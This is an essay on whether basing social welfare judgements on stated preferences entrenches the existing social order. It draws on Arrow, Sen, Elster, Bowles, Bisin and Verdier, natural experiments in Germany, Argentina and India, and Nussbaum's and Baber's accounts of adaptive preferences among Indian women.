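# Do stated preferences entrench the existing social order when they set the goals of social welfare?

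## The argument, its premises and its terms

Welfare economists compare policies and institutions by how well off they leave the people who live under them, which they mostly judge by how far those people's preferences are satisfied. An old objection is that people learn what to prefer from the society they grow up in, so a planner who maximises the satisfaction of their preferences will tend to keep that society as it is. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the political theorist Jon Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice if the wants come from "a process that preempts the choice".

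The objection combines a moral claim, a psychological claim and an arithmetical claim. A reader can accept one and reject the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function is a rule that turns individuals' preferences or utilities into one ranking of social states. A social state is a full description of how things stand in a society: who does which work, who owns what, which laws apply. A utility is a number that represents how highly a person ranks a state. The simplest social welfare function adds the numbers up:

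W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in state x, and state x ranks above state y when W(x) is greater than W(y). Adding up utilities in this way goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) observes that economists still commonly presume it. The sum does not take account of how utility is distributed. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen's 1998 Nobel lecture, gives the example of a person who gets less enjoyment out of income, say because of a handicap. In the utilitarian ideal, this person would receive a smaller share of income because the same money adds more to the total elsewhere. People who have learned to want little are in a similar position, since their gains and losses change the sum only slightly.

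Adding people's preferences also requires a common scale. If Ann's three points and Ben's three points do not express the same strength of preference, their sum is meaningless. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded many economists that such comparisons between people had no scientific basis. Sen recounts that the profession then relied on the Pareto comparison, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This criterion cannot rank a change that benefits some people and harms others, as most reforms worth debating do.

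Kenneth Arrow, in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), sought a more ambitious method that also avoided comparing the strength of people's preferences. His social welfare function takes each person's ranking of the alternatives and returns a ranking for society. His impossibility theorem shows that no such function can meet a few mild conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives an example with three voters that suggests why. One ranks the options A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so majority voting yields no ranking.

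The theorem concerns how to combine preferences, which is a different problem from the one at issue here. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) grants that economists might one day learn to measure and compare the strength of preferences, but argues that his objections would still apply because they concern the preferences being combined.

### Stated and revealed preferences

There are two main ways to identify the preferences that set the goals of social welfare. A stated preference is what a person says she prefers, in a survey, a vote, or a rating of the kind that developers use to train AI systems. A revealed preference is what observers infer from her choices. Economists have tended to rely on choices. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006)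 most economists did not follow him that far. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed to a problem with defining preference this way. If a preference just is a choice, it can no longer explain the choice, and from a household's decision not to recycle its newspapers we learn only that it did not recycle them (Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*).

Choices reveal preferences only among the options on offer. Where the law bars women from paid work, a woman cannot show that she wants a job by choosing one, but she can say so in a survey. Revealed preferences therefore lean towards existing institutions even if upbringing has no effect on what people want. This makes the preference-based approach easier to defend when it uses stated preferences, so the objection is serious if it holds for them too.

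Stated preferences have a weakness of their own because stating a preference is an act. Elster notes that a person may get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her preferences. The argument about the existing order is separate from this problem, since it applies even if everyone answers sincerely.

### Values as given

Arrow's function takes only a list of individual rankings as its input, so two societies with identical lists must get identical results, even if one reached its list by open debate and the other by indoctrination. No list can be excluded, because one of Arrow's conditions, as Sen sets them out, is that the function must work for every conceivable set of individual preferences.

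Elster spells out the assumption behind this in a summary of social choice theory, citing Arrow's book. Theorists in this tradition take preferences as given. They suppose that the political process does not change preferences and that the set of available alternatives has no causal influence on them. The second supposition can be false even when the first is true, since voters may have grown up wanting only what was available even if the vote itself changes nobody's mind.

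Few economists ever believed that wants arise from nothing. In a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Milton Friedman defended treating wants as fixed on the grounds of a division of labour, in which psychologists study where wants come from and economists trace what follows from them. Albert and Hahnel answer that economists cannot compare the welfare properties of whole economic systems without a view on how those systems form preferences. Each position holds for questions of a different scale. Economists can safely hold tastes constant when they study a small tax on sugar, but not when they compare two ways of organising work and family, because tastes themselves differ between the two.

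### Four premises

The argument that preference-based welfare judgements entrench the existing order then runs as follows.

1. Preferences set the goals of social welfare.
2. The existing order forms people's preferences.
3. Preferences that people form in this way favour the existing order.
4. Maximising the satisfaction of those preferences therefore helps to keep the existing order.

In this argument, the "existing order" means the current institutions, roles and distribution of advantages. Entrenching that order means making it harder to replace than it would be if people had formed their preferences independently of it.

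The claim that preferences should set the goals of social welfare is a moral one, and it comes in several strengths. On the preference satisfaction view, a person is better off to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, distinguishes economists who hold this view from others who treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person. The objection that preferences entrench the existing social order takes a different form in each case. If preferences are evidence, a society that shapes them makes that evidence less reliable, and the remedy is to measure welfare better. If welfare consists only in satisfying preferences, there is no further good that they could fail to reflect.

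Fumagalli also separates actual preferences from informed ones, meaning those a person would have without limits of information, cognitive ability or self-control. Using informed preferences helps less than one might hope, because these limits don't include upbringing. A woman may know every relevant fact about paid work, reason flawlessly, and still have little desire for it because of how she was raised.

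The claims that the existing order forms preferences and that those preferences favour the order are both empirical, and the second does not follow from the first. Socialisation is the forming of preferences and values by family, school, peers, media, work and law, and its strength varies from one preference to another. It can also produce opposition to the institutions involved. Elster describes people who come to want what is within reach, but also "counter-adaptive" preferences, in which people want something more because it is forbidden, and anti-conformity, the drive to differ from others. Sunstein argues that when the law grants a right to one party, that party often values it more than it would have if the right had gone to someone else, and the party without it values it less. This effect favours whatever allocation exists. Evidence is needed to establish which tendency prevails in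 a given society.

"Favour" can mean that people prefer the existing order outright, or only that they object to it less than they would have done after a different upbringing. The second, weaker meaning is enough for the argument.

The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Its "therefore" is valid only if the tilt in people's preferences is large enough to change the ranking and somebody acts on the ranking. The list also omits a moral premise, that keeping the order in this way is bad. Someone who admires the order could accept all four premises and be glad of them.

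### The village

In an invented example, a village of 60 women and 40 men must choose between two social orders. Order S bars women from paid work and order R does not. Each villager honestly states, on a common scale, how many points better they think R is than S, using a negative number if they think S is better. The village adds up the points and ranks R higher if the sum is positive.

| Order in which people grew up | Each woman | Each man | Sum | Order that ranks higher |
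|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +1 | −2 | 60 − 80 = −20 | S |
| R | +4 | −2 | 240 − 80 = +160 | R |

Women who grew up under S would mildly like the bar lifted, while women who grew up under R would strongly object to its introduction. The men give the same answer in both cases. The village keeps whichever order it starts with, because the preferences that order produced, taken together, favor keeping it.

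Everyone has reported their preferences truthfully, the count is correct, and every woman in the village prefers R. The result comes from how strongly the women prefer it and from the choice of rule. A simple majority vote would bring in R by 60 to 40 however people were brought up, because a vote ignores the strength of preferences. A rule that permitted only Pareto improvements would keep whichever of S and R the village already had, since either change makes someone worse off. But that rule would protect the starting point even if upbringing had no effect on preferences, so its bias does not come from socialisation. The argument about preference formation has to show a bias beyond any built into the rule.

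Let w be the women's average answer. With the men at −2, R ranks higher when 60w is greater than 80, that is, when w is above about 1.33. Suppose that growing up under S had lowered the women's answer from 4 to 1.5 rather than to 1. This would still be heavy socialisation, since their preference would have lost more than half its strength. Yet the sum would be 90 − 80 = +10, and the village would replace S. Socialisation therefore entrenches S only when it lowers the total enough to change the ranking.

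A few people could also swing the total back to R. If seven of the 60 women had grown up elsewhere and answered +4 while the other 53 answered +1, the women's points would come to 81 and R would win by one point. An order that relies on muted objections is vulnerable to small changes in who is asked. If the women under S had answered −1 instead, R would have needed 29 such newcomers to win.

A harder problem is finding a baseline for the comparison. S is entrenched if it would lose had the women formed their preferences independently of S. The +4 does not supply that baseline, because R shaped the preferences it measures. If women whom neither order had influenced would say +1.2, S would have stayed anyway, and its schools and customs made no difference to the outcome. If they would say +2, those schools and customs kept S in place. Sunstein doubts that anyone could find such a number. He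 argues that where the law has influenced preferences, there is no way to identify those that would exist without it. This is as much a problem for the critic, who needs a baseline to give "entrench" a definite meaning, as for planners who want to take people as they are.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Critics who call preference-based welfare judgements conservative may have any of three complaints in mind, and the village pulls them apart.

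One claim is that the existing order ranks too high. Calling the ranking mistaken requires a standard outside it. The figures alone do not establish that R is better, since S is ahead by 20 on one set of preferences and R is ahead by 160 on another. Anyone who concludes that the first result is the faulty one needs a reason to trust the women of R over the women of S. There may be good reasons, but they are moral reasons and cannot be derived from the points.

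Another complaint is that the order reproduces the preferences that support it. Women raised under S mind the bar only a little, so the village adds up their answers and keeps S, and their daughters are raised under S too. This causal claim can also be true of an order that deserves its rank. In the village it is also true of R, with a far larger margin. In this sense, an egalitarian society that teaches its children to value equality is as conservative as any other.

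The last is that criticism of the order loses its standing. A woman in S might say that the bar is unjust. A planner who recognises only preferences can count her objection as points in favour of R, but cannot register that she might be right. Manski would count more of her view, because he wants social welfare functions to express people's actual preferences in full, including their beliefs about fairness. He accepts that some people favour inequality and would discriminate against certain groups. In the village, the planner would then count her sense of justice, but also the conviction of any neighbour who has learned that a woman's place is at home, each weighted by its strength. She could still win by persuasion if enough other women came to share her view and their average rose above 1.33. Until then, the planner would have to tell her that S is the better order, and would have to tell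 her the opposite once the total changed sign, even though the bar itself had not changed.

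## How upbringing and institutions form preferences

### Mill, Marx and Rawls

The idea that a social order forms its members' preferences is much older than welfare economics. John Stuart Mill used it in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) to argue against the claim that women were naturally suited to obedience. He wrote that what people called women's nature was "an eminently artificial thing", because men had stunted some of women's capacities and forced the growth of others. He compared it to a tree kept half in a vapour bath and half in snow, whose owners believe it grew that way by itself.

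Mill also explained why men's power over women in particular would shape what people want. Most masters need only obedience, which they can get through fear, but men also wanted women's affection, so they used education to make women willing to obey. Girls learned that a good woman submits and lives for others. A wife also had strong practical reasons to become what men liked, since she could get money, company and social standing only through her husband.

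Mill's opponents replied that women accepted their position. He answered that many did not, and pointed to the thousands who had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. He thought the silence of the others proved little, because people under a long-established power complain first about its abuses and only later about the power itself. These answers are in slight tension, since every petitioner is evidence that upbringing had not worked on everyone. But upbringing can keep an order in place without succeeding completely, as it does in the village, where the women raised under order S want the bar on paid work lifted, but only mildly.

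Mill thought that nobody could know what women would want by nature as long as people had seen the sexes in only one relation to each other. An observer would have to subtract every effect of education and circumstance and look at what was left. Sunstein later described this missing baseline. Mill proposed opening the occupations to women and seeing what they chose. This avoids the need for a baseline, but it assumes that women's choices deserve more trust once the law stops barring them from occupations.

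Ten years earlier, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Karl Marx had made the general claim that it is people's "social existence that determines their consciousness". In his theory, law, politics and ideas rest on the relations in which people produce what they live on, and above all on who owns what. He warned against judging a period by its own consciousness, just as one would not judge a man by his opinion of himself. A planner who adds up stated preferences does roughly what Marx warned against. Yet Marx did not expect any order to last forever, because he thought growing productive capacity would come into conflict with existing property relations. People would become aware of the conflict and fight it out in politics, law and religion, so an economy would eventually produce its own opponents.

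In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls considered it obvious that an economic system not only satisfies existing wants but is also "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future". He allowed that a utilitarian can take this into account by asking which wants each system would produce and which system would bring more satisfaction in the long run. But that forecast still has to start from present desires and conditions, so a society's starting point may always influence where it goes.

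### How markets, jobs and schools change what people want

Mill explained how preferences form through education, but many later writers offered no mechanism. In his review *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) complained that most of them assumed a fit between economic structures and values without explaining how one produced the other. He described five ways this could happen. As a test, he proposed that an institution has changed preferences only if people carry the new behaviour into situations where the institution is absent. A fuel tax that makes people drive less, for example, has changed their incentives but may not have changed their preferences.

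The way a choice is framed can change how people behave, but Bowles knew of no evidence that the effect outlasts the setting. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran experiments in which one person proposed how to share a sum of money with another. Proposers offered less when they had won their role in a trivia quiz and the instructions described an exchange than when they got the role by chance and were told to divide $10. Bowles took this to mean that market-like settings bring out selfish responses that people already have. In a comparison of four countries, the most generous offers came from the United States and Yugoslavia, apparently the most and the least market-like of the group.

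Rewards may also change preferences themselves. In many experiments, people who were paid for an activity came to like it less. William Upton tested this in the field with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, offering money to only some of them. Among people whose past donations showed strong motivation, those offered money were substantially less likely to give blood. Among the weakly motivated, the offer had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. Close supervision and imposed deadlines seem to have similar effects to payment, so Bowles did not blame money itself.

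Later results are mixed. Sethi's *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* cites a Swedish study in which modest payments raised COVID-19 vaccination rates and an American trial in which incentives had negative effects on hesitant people. Researchers also disagree about whether Ohio's million-dollar vaccine lottery worked. We can't tell from vaccination rates under a payment scheme whether the payments changed people's preferences or only their incentives.

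Markets may also weaken norms of trust and generosity. A reputation for honesty is worth more among people who meet repeatedly and can learn about each other than among strangers who trade once. Bowles cites Florencia Mallon's history of the central highlands of Peru in the early twentieth century, where households owed labour to communal roads and irrigation. Men who left to work in distant mines began to send cash instead. Richer peasants sold their produce far away and no longer depended on their neighbours. The villages eventually lost the power to enforce the obligation, and the practice declined. Bowles calls his claims about norms conjectures, because a proper test would have to compare whole populations under different institutions.

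The evidence is better for the effects of people's daily tasks. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in their children. When Kohn's group followed people over time, they found that independent people were somewhat more likely to end up in independent jobs, but the effect of the job on the person remained robust. Robert Karasek studied a panel of Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were experimenting with the design of jobs. When workers' jobs became more passive or more active, their behavior in leisure and politics changed in the same direction. The results were significant in eight of nine subpopulations, with education and family class held constant. These effects pass Bowles's test because leisure and politics lie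 outside the workplace.

Institutions also influence preferences by changing how children learn. One comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies found that how people made their living predicted fairly accurately whether they trained their children to comply or to assert themselves. For industrial societies, Bowles had only two parallel American studies from the early 1970s. Richard Edwards found that supervisors gave high ratings to workers whose colleagues described them as dependable and punctual, and low ratings to those described as creative and independent. Peter Meyer found that the same traits predicted high-school grades after controlling for test scores.

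Together with Kohn's results, this suggests a cycle that would help to preserve a hierarchy. Parents who take orders at work value obedience in their children, schools reward it, and the children grow up suited to jobs in which they take orders. The evidence is weakest on the role of schools. Bowles did not think the two studies were a satisfactory basis for generalising, and pointed out that nobody knew whether schools produce the traits they reward.

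He judged most of the effects reported in the literature plausible, but thought few had evidence that would convince a determined sceptic. Not all the effects favour the existing order. Feminist values spread rapidly as more women took paid jobs, which suggests that a change in one institution can undermine support for another.

### A model of cultural transmission

Whether upbringing preserves a social order depends on how well each set of values passes from one generation to the next. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001). Each family has one parent and one child, and each person has one of two traits, a or b, which can represent any difference in preferences. A parent with trait a passes it on directly with probability d_a. If that fails, the child copies a random member of the population, who represents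 teachers, peers and other role models. The same process applies to parents with trait b, who succeed with probability d_b.

Let q be the share of the population with trait a. The child of an a parent then acquires a with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q, and the child of a b parent acquires it with probability (1 − d_b)q. Weighting these by the numbers of a and b parents gives the change in q over one generation:

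change in q = q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 parents believe a woman's place is at home (trait a) and 200 do not (trait b), with d_a = 0.5 and d_b = 0.3.

| | Children who learn the trait from their parent | Children who copy a and end with a | Children who copy b and end with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 a families | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 200 b families | 60 | 112 | 28 |

In the next generation, 400 + 320 + 112 = 832 people have trait a. The formula gives the same result, since the share with the trait rises by 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, from 0.8 to 0.832. If the two probabilities stay fixed, the share passes 95 per cent in the eighth generation and keeps approaching 100.

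If d_a and d_b are equal, however, the shares do not change. The majority gains converts from the minority but loses exactly as many, because it has more children to lose. Random copying by itself therefore preserves whatever mixture of values a society already has. This is conservative in one sense, but it does not make the dominant view more dominant.

Bisin and Verdier let the probabilities depend on how much effort parents choose to make. They assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's future choices by the parents' own preferences, an assumption they call "imperfect empathy". Every parent therefore wants a child with the parent's own trait. Parents in a large majority can make less effort than parents in a small minority, because a child who copies a stranger will probably copy the majority trait. Bisin and Verdier prove that if effort falls as a trait becomes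 more common, and falls to zero when everybody has it, any mixed population moves towards the same mixture, in which both traits survive.

For instance, let d_a = 0.9(1 − q) and d_b = 0.3q. Parents with trait a are now three times as determined as parents with trait b would be if their trait were equally common. But when q is 80 per cent, d_a is only 0.18 while d_b is 0.24, so trait a becomes less common. Its share keeps falling towards 75 per cent, where the two probabilities are equal. It would fall towards the same point if it started at 99 per cent.

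A surviving minority of a quarter would be 15 of the village's 60 women, which could decide the outcome, since seven who objected strongly were enough to replace S. So if minority families really do try harder, the model gives a definite reason to doubt that socialisation entrenches an order. In a later survey, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier report pervasive evidence that ethnic and religious traits survive across generations, which is consistent with minority families trying harder.

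The surviving minority need not be reformers. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2009) extended the model to many traits in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions*, and the groups that lasted tended to be those less tolerant of other people's traits. Reversing the assumption about effort can also reverse the result. If a dominant group's parents try harder because schools and neighbours support them, d_a exceeds d_b whenever a is in the majority, and under the same equation the population becomes uniform. A government could produce a similar effect by closing the minority's schools, which would lower d_b directly.

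Children may also be disproportionately likely to copy common traits. Bowles includes such conformism in a model in which a trait spreads partly because it benefits those who have it and partly because it is common. Let p be the share of people with trait x, k the share at which conformism favours neither trait, σ the strength of conformism and α its weight relative to benefits. The share with trait x stays constant when the extra benefit of the rival trait y equals ασ(p − k)/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5, a trait shared by 90 per cent of people can withstand a rival that benefits its holders by up to 0.4 units more, compared with only 0.1 units for a trait shared by 60 per cent. A common preference can therefore outlast a better alternative, and the more common it is, the larger the difference in benefits it can withstand. Bowles's model and that of Bisin and Verdier thus have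 opposite implications for common traits, and which effect is stronger is likely to vary between a taste in food and a religion.

### Natural experiments

Comparing people who live under different institutions rarely shows how those institutions shaped their preferences, because people partly choose where to live and which institutions to support. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which something other than people's own choices determined which institutions they lived under.

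The division of Germany made it possible to study how institutions shape preferences. The Allied armies drew the line that put some Germans under communism and others under a market economy, and reunification brought both groups under the same laws in 1990. In 2007, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln published a comparison of the two groups based on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey that had asked people in 1997 and 2002 how far the state should take responsibility for their financial security, for example in unemployment, illness and old age. East Germans wanted a larger role for the state, even after the economists allowed for differences in economic circumstances. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. It was also closing, and the economists estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

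Forty-five years of communism thus left East Germans in favour of a protective state, one of the system's main features, long after the system itself had gone. Yet East Germans had also protested in large numbers against their government in 1989. Socialisation can leave a population attached to parts of a social order but still willing to overthrow it.

In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied a piece of land on the edge of Buenos Aires. The authorities later expropriated the owners to give the squatters titles. Some owners accepted the compensation, so the families on their plots became legal owners. Others fought the expropriation in court, which left the families on their plots without titles. The squatters had no say in what the owners did. Rafael Di Tella, Sebastián Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who published their results in 2007, asked both groups of squatters whether, for example,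 money matters for happiness and whether a person can succeed without the support of a large group. Squatters with titles scored 20 per cent higher on an index of such pro-market beliefs than those without, and close to the general population of Buenos Aires, although their lives otherwise resembled those of their neighbours.

This is stronger evidence of cause than the German comparison, because the families were neighbours and differed mainly in who had owned their plots. But it measures preferences less directly. Someone who has just received a house through the law may have learned something true about how far individual effort is rewarded, without coming to want anything different. The answers still matter for welfare judgements, because beliefs about whether effort is rewarded are likely to affect what people say about taxes and property.

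The evidence closest to an experiment comes from India. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of the top positions on village councils for women, and in the states studied, officials chose the reserved villages at random. In 2012, Lori Beaman and colleagues reported on 8,453 surveys of adolescents and their parents in 495 villages in West Bengal. Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters. In villages that had had a woman leader for two election cycles, this gap was 25 per cent smaller than in villages where the post had never been reserved, and the gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32 per cent smaller. The gender gap in schooling had disappeared. The researchers found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they concluded that the leaders had influenced families mainly as role models.

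However, an earlier study of the same reform (Beaman and colleagues, 2009) found that living under a woman leader did not reduce villagers' stated preference for male leaders, even though it led them to judge women leaders as more effective and weakened their stereotypes about what women do. Women also became more likely to stand for and win council seats after two elections under the quota. A planner who relied only on the stated preference for male leaders would have missed these changes.

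### Reforms that create their own support

Each of these institutional changes moved some preferences or beliefs towards the new arrangement. East Germans came to want less from the state, squatters with titles came to think more like other property owners, and families under women leaders wanted more for their daughters. Once a reform is introduced, it can increase support for itself, as with R in the village.

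If the village adopted R against the total, and the women's average answer rose steadily from 1 to 4 over thirty years, it would pass the threshold of 1.33 in the fourth year, and from then on a new count would favour R. The reform would have to survive only the first few years, when it would be a mistake by the planner's own method. That period would be shorter if the starting deficit were smaller and longer if values changed more slowly. The men's answers would not have to change, though the men might grow more hostile, which would raise the threshold.

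Expectations can decide which way such a process runs. *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000) describes a society in which people vote on which goods the government provides, and parents influence which goods their children will want. Parents raise their children according to the votes they foresee, and that upbringing affects how the children vote. The same society can therefore follow more than one path, each made real by people's expectation of it. For example, parents who expect a law that keeps women at home to last may raise daughters for that life who then help to keep the law, while parents who expect its repeal may raise daughters who vote against it.

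A stable fit between a society's values and its institutions is no evidence that people are doing well. Bowles (2011), in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, models a society in which markets weaken civic virtues such as honesty and generosity, and people rely more on markets when those virtues are scarce. The society eventually settles at a point where both its values and its reliance on markets stop changing. Even then, a planner could make it richer by restricting markets, because people deciding how to do business with each other ignore the effect on everyone's values. Bowles assumes that markets erode virtue more than the alternatives do, so the model shows only that a stable order can leave people materially worse off than they could be, not that market societies actually do so.

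Keeping S requires no one to act, but replacing it with R requires someone to act while the total is still negative. In India the national parliament acted, in Buenos Aires the authorities did, and in East Germany it was a large part of the population, whose preferences communism had supposedly formed. A planner who follows current preferences will not take that step in the village. She could justify it by counting the preferences that R would later produce, but the founders of S could have defended the bar in the same way, by pointing to how little their granddaughters would mind it.

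## How people come to want what is within reach

A girl in the village who grows up under order S learns from her parents and teachers that paid work is for men. Even if nobody taught her this, she might come to want a job less, because it is painful to keep wanting something she can't have. Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that a person has changed to fit what she can get. If people often adapt their preferences this way, an institution that limits their options may also weaken their objections to the limits, without help from schools or custom.

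### The fox and the grapes

*Sour grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and loses interest in them. Elster points out that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from this fox. Elster objects that the fox lost interest because he could not have the grapes, so a planner cannot use that lack of interest to justify giving them to someone else.

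On Elster's account, the fox's desires change without his deciding to change them. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes* describes a drive that works "behind his back" to bring them into line with the world. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately changes her own desires. A violinist who injures her hand, for example, may set out to care more about teaching, knowing what she is giving up and why. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this kind of discipline. The fox has deceived himself about the grapes, so he has not achieved what they teach, though he may seem to have. A Buddhist would give up the craving and still see the fruit as it is.

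The violinist and the fox would both tell a surveyor that they don't mind, so stated preferences alone can't show which process shaped them. Elster thought that people who plan their character tend to learn to value what they still have, while people who react like the fox tend to think less of what they can't have.

The fable of the fox and the grapes leaves open whether the fox has changed his belief about these grapes or his taste for sweet fruit. If he only has a false belief, tasting one grape would correct it, and a planner who used informed preferences would count his loss. If he has stopped liking sweet fruit, no information about the grapes will restore his desire for them.

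To detect adaptation, Elster considers what would happen to a preference if the person had more options. Suppose the law under S bars a woman from working, and she says she does not want a job. If she would want one as soon as the law allowed it, the bar explains her earlier indifference. If she would still not want one, the bar cannot be the explanation. But people also learn from having more options, so Elster needs a way to tell adaptation from learning. A man who has always preferred the country may move to a city and come to prefer that. If he moves back and his old preference returns, he probably just gets used to wherever he lives. If he goes on missing the city, he has learned something from living in both places, and his new preference is better informed.

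A planner can rarely run this test without making the decision it was meant to inform. In the village, she would have to lift the bar to find out how much women wanted it lifted. She could first lift it for ten women, but their neighbours would still disapprove of their working, so the ten might value their jobs less than women would under R.

If people adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them and their preferences would be no guide to choosing one, as the preface to *Sour grapes* points out. In the village, people would come to want S under S as much as they would come to want R under R. A planner who counted the preferences that each order would eventually produce would have no reason to choose either, while a planner who counted present preferences would always keep the existing order. Adaptation favours the existing order here because the planner asks people what they want when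 only that order has had the chance to shape them.

### Sen on deprivation and small desires

Amartya Sen was concerned with people who lack food, medical care or rest and have learned to expect no better. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) begins with a harm that researchers can measure without asking people how they feel. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries as a whole had 97. With Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women. Sen linked such gaps to inequalities between men and women, including in food and medical attention.

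Observers often reported that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it on behalf of her family. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Sen replied that a woman who does not distinguish her own interests from her family's is unlikely to object when the family gives her less, so her attitude helps sustain the inequality. He wrote that severe inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". He also thought these attitudes could change quickly when women entered politics or took work outside the home.

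According to Sen, deprived people might not object because they are used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope, resigned to fate, or convinced that the established order is legitimate. These reasons call for different responses from a planner. A woman who doesn't know that change is possible may want it as soon as someone describes it to her, while one without hope may already want it badly but see no point in saying so. A woman who thinks the order is legitimate may understand the alternative and still reject it. Resignation is the closest to sour grapes, because a resigned woman has cut down her desires to avoid disappointment.

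Sen considered it sensible for deprived people to want what is within reach, given what they believe about their prospects. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, notes that Sen's argument differs from Elster's partly because Sen refers to underdogs' need to survive. For someone with very little, being content with small things may be a way to keep going.

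A planner who measures deprivation by happiness or by the satisfaction of desires will therefore underestimate it. Sen concluded that an underfed and overworked person is badly off, however high their measured utility. This conclusion needs a standard of well-being that is independent of utility, and Sen used what a person is able to do or be. He still thought perceptions mattered as causes, because they affect which household arrangements survive. Someone who rejects Sen's standard can still accept that low expectations help unequal households to last.

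The causal claim has also met some resistance. *Cooperative conflicts and gender relations* reports on games run in south-eastern Uganda in 2005 to study how husbands and wives manage household money, and it questions Sen's emphasis on women's low perception of their own welfare. Experiments in one district can't settle how women elsewhere see themselves, but they are a reason not to assume that unequal households depend on wives failing to notice their own interests.

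### Nussbaum's cases

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum built her account in *Women and Human Development* around particular women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women who depended on men had to put up with it. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. Eventually she left, and she later spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

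Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, but she did not protest. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework, and she did not see this as wrong either. According to Nussbaum, she took it to be the way things were and spent no time wishing for anything else.

Nussbaum also talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before the government ran a programme to raise their awareness, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not considered themselves malnourished. By the time Nussbaum met them, they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to return to their old way of life.

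Nussbaum criticizes subjective welfarism, the position that all existing preferences count equally and that social choice should aggregate them. She argues that it makes radical criticism of unjust institutions impossible. Its supporters would have to say that the kiln should go on paying Jayamma less because she has accepted it, and that the women in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water as long as they did not agitate for it. Nussbaum starts instead from a list of capabilities that everyone should have. She also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them. It matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes.

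Andhra Pradesh comes closest of these cases to meeting Elster's test, since the women have known both conditions and prefer the new one. Their change also looks more like learning than a recovery from sour grapes, because the programme taught them facts about hygiene and nutrition. But the programme also set out to change what they wanted, and Nussbaum acknowledges that critics accuse feminists who work this way of brainwashing women. She answers in part that tradition and intimidation also manipulate people's preferences, including their preference for basic liberties. A planner who leaves those preferences alone therefore leaves earlier manipulation in place.

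### The best of bad options

When Nussbaum refers to a preference for putting up with abuse, she adds "if that's what we should call it". The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that we should not call it a preference. In her view, the women in Nussbaum's examples do not prefer their lives to better ones, and would choose differently if they had other options and knew about them.

Suppose Jayamma's first choice is to work at the kiln for equal pay, her second is to work there for unequal pay, and her last is to have no work. The kiln doesn't offer equal pay, so she takes unequal pay, and she keeps quiet because a complaint would achieve nothing. Her behaviour shows only that she prefers unequal pay to no work, as almost anyone in her position would. If a planner could introduce equal pay, that would be an improvement by her own preferences.

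On this reading, the preference satisfaction view implies that she is badly off because she is not getting what she most wants, and so it supports reform. Baber accepts that some people do acquire a taste for conditions that others consider bad, but argues that even they are typically better off when they get what they now want. If they are badly off, she argues, it is because they cannot get something they would like more.

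Much of the disagreement depends on what a surveyor asks. Jayamma may give very different answers to "Are you content with your wages?" and "Would you rather have the same wages as the men?" Someone who measures contentment, or who infers preferences from the lack of protest, will conclude that she wants things to stay as they are. Baber's reply works best when a planner describes options that do not yet exist and lets people rank them.

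The details of Vasanti's story support Baber. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, so even while she stayed, she would presumably have preferred a marriage without it. Jayamma is a harder case because, as Nussbaum describes her, she did not even feel wronged. But people can want higher pay without believing that anyone owes it to them. Jayamma may have, and in that case her preferences could support equal pay even though she saw nothing unjust in unequal pay.

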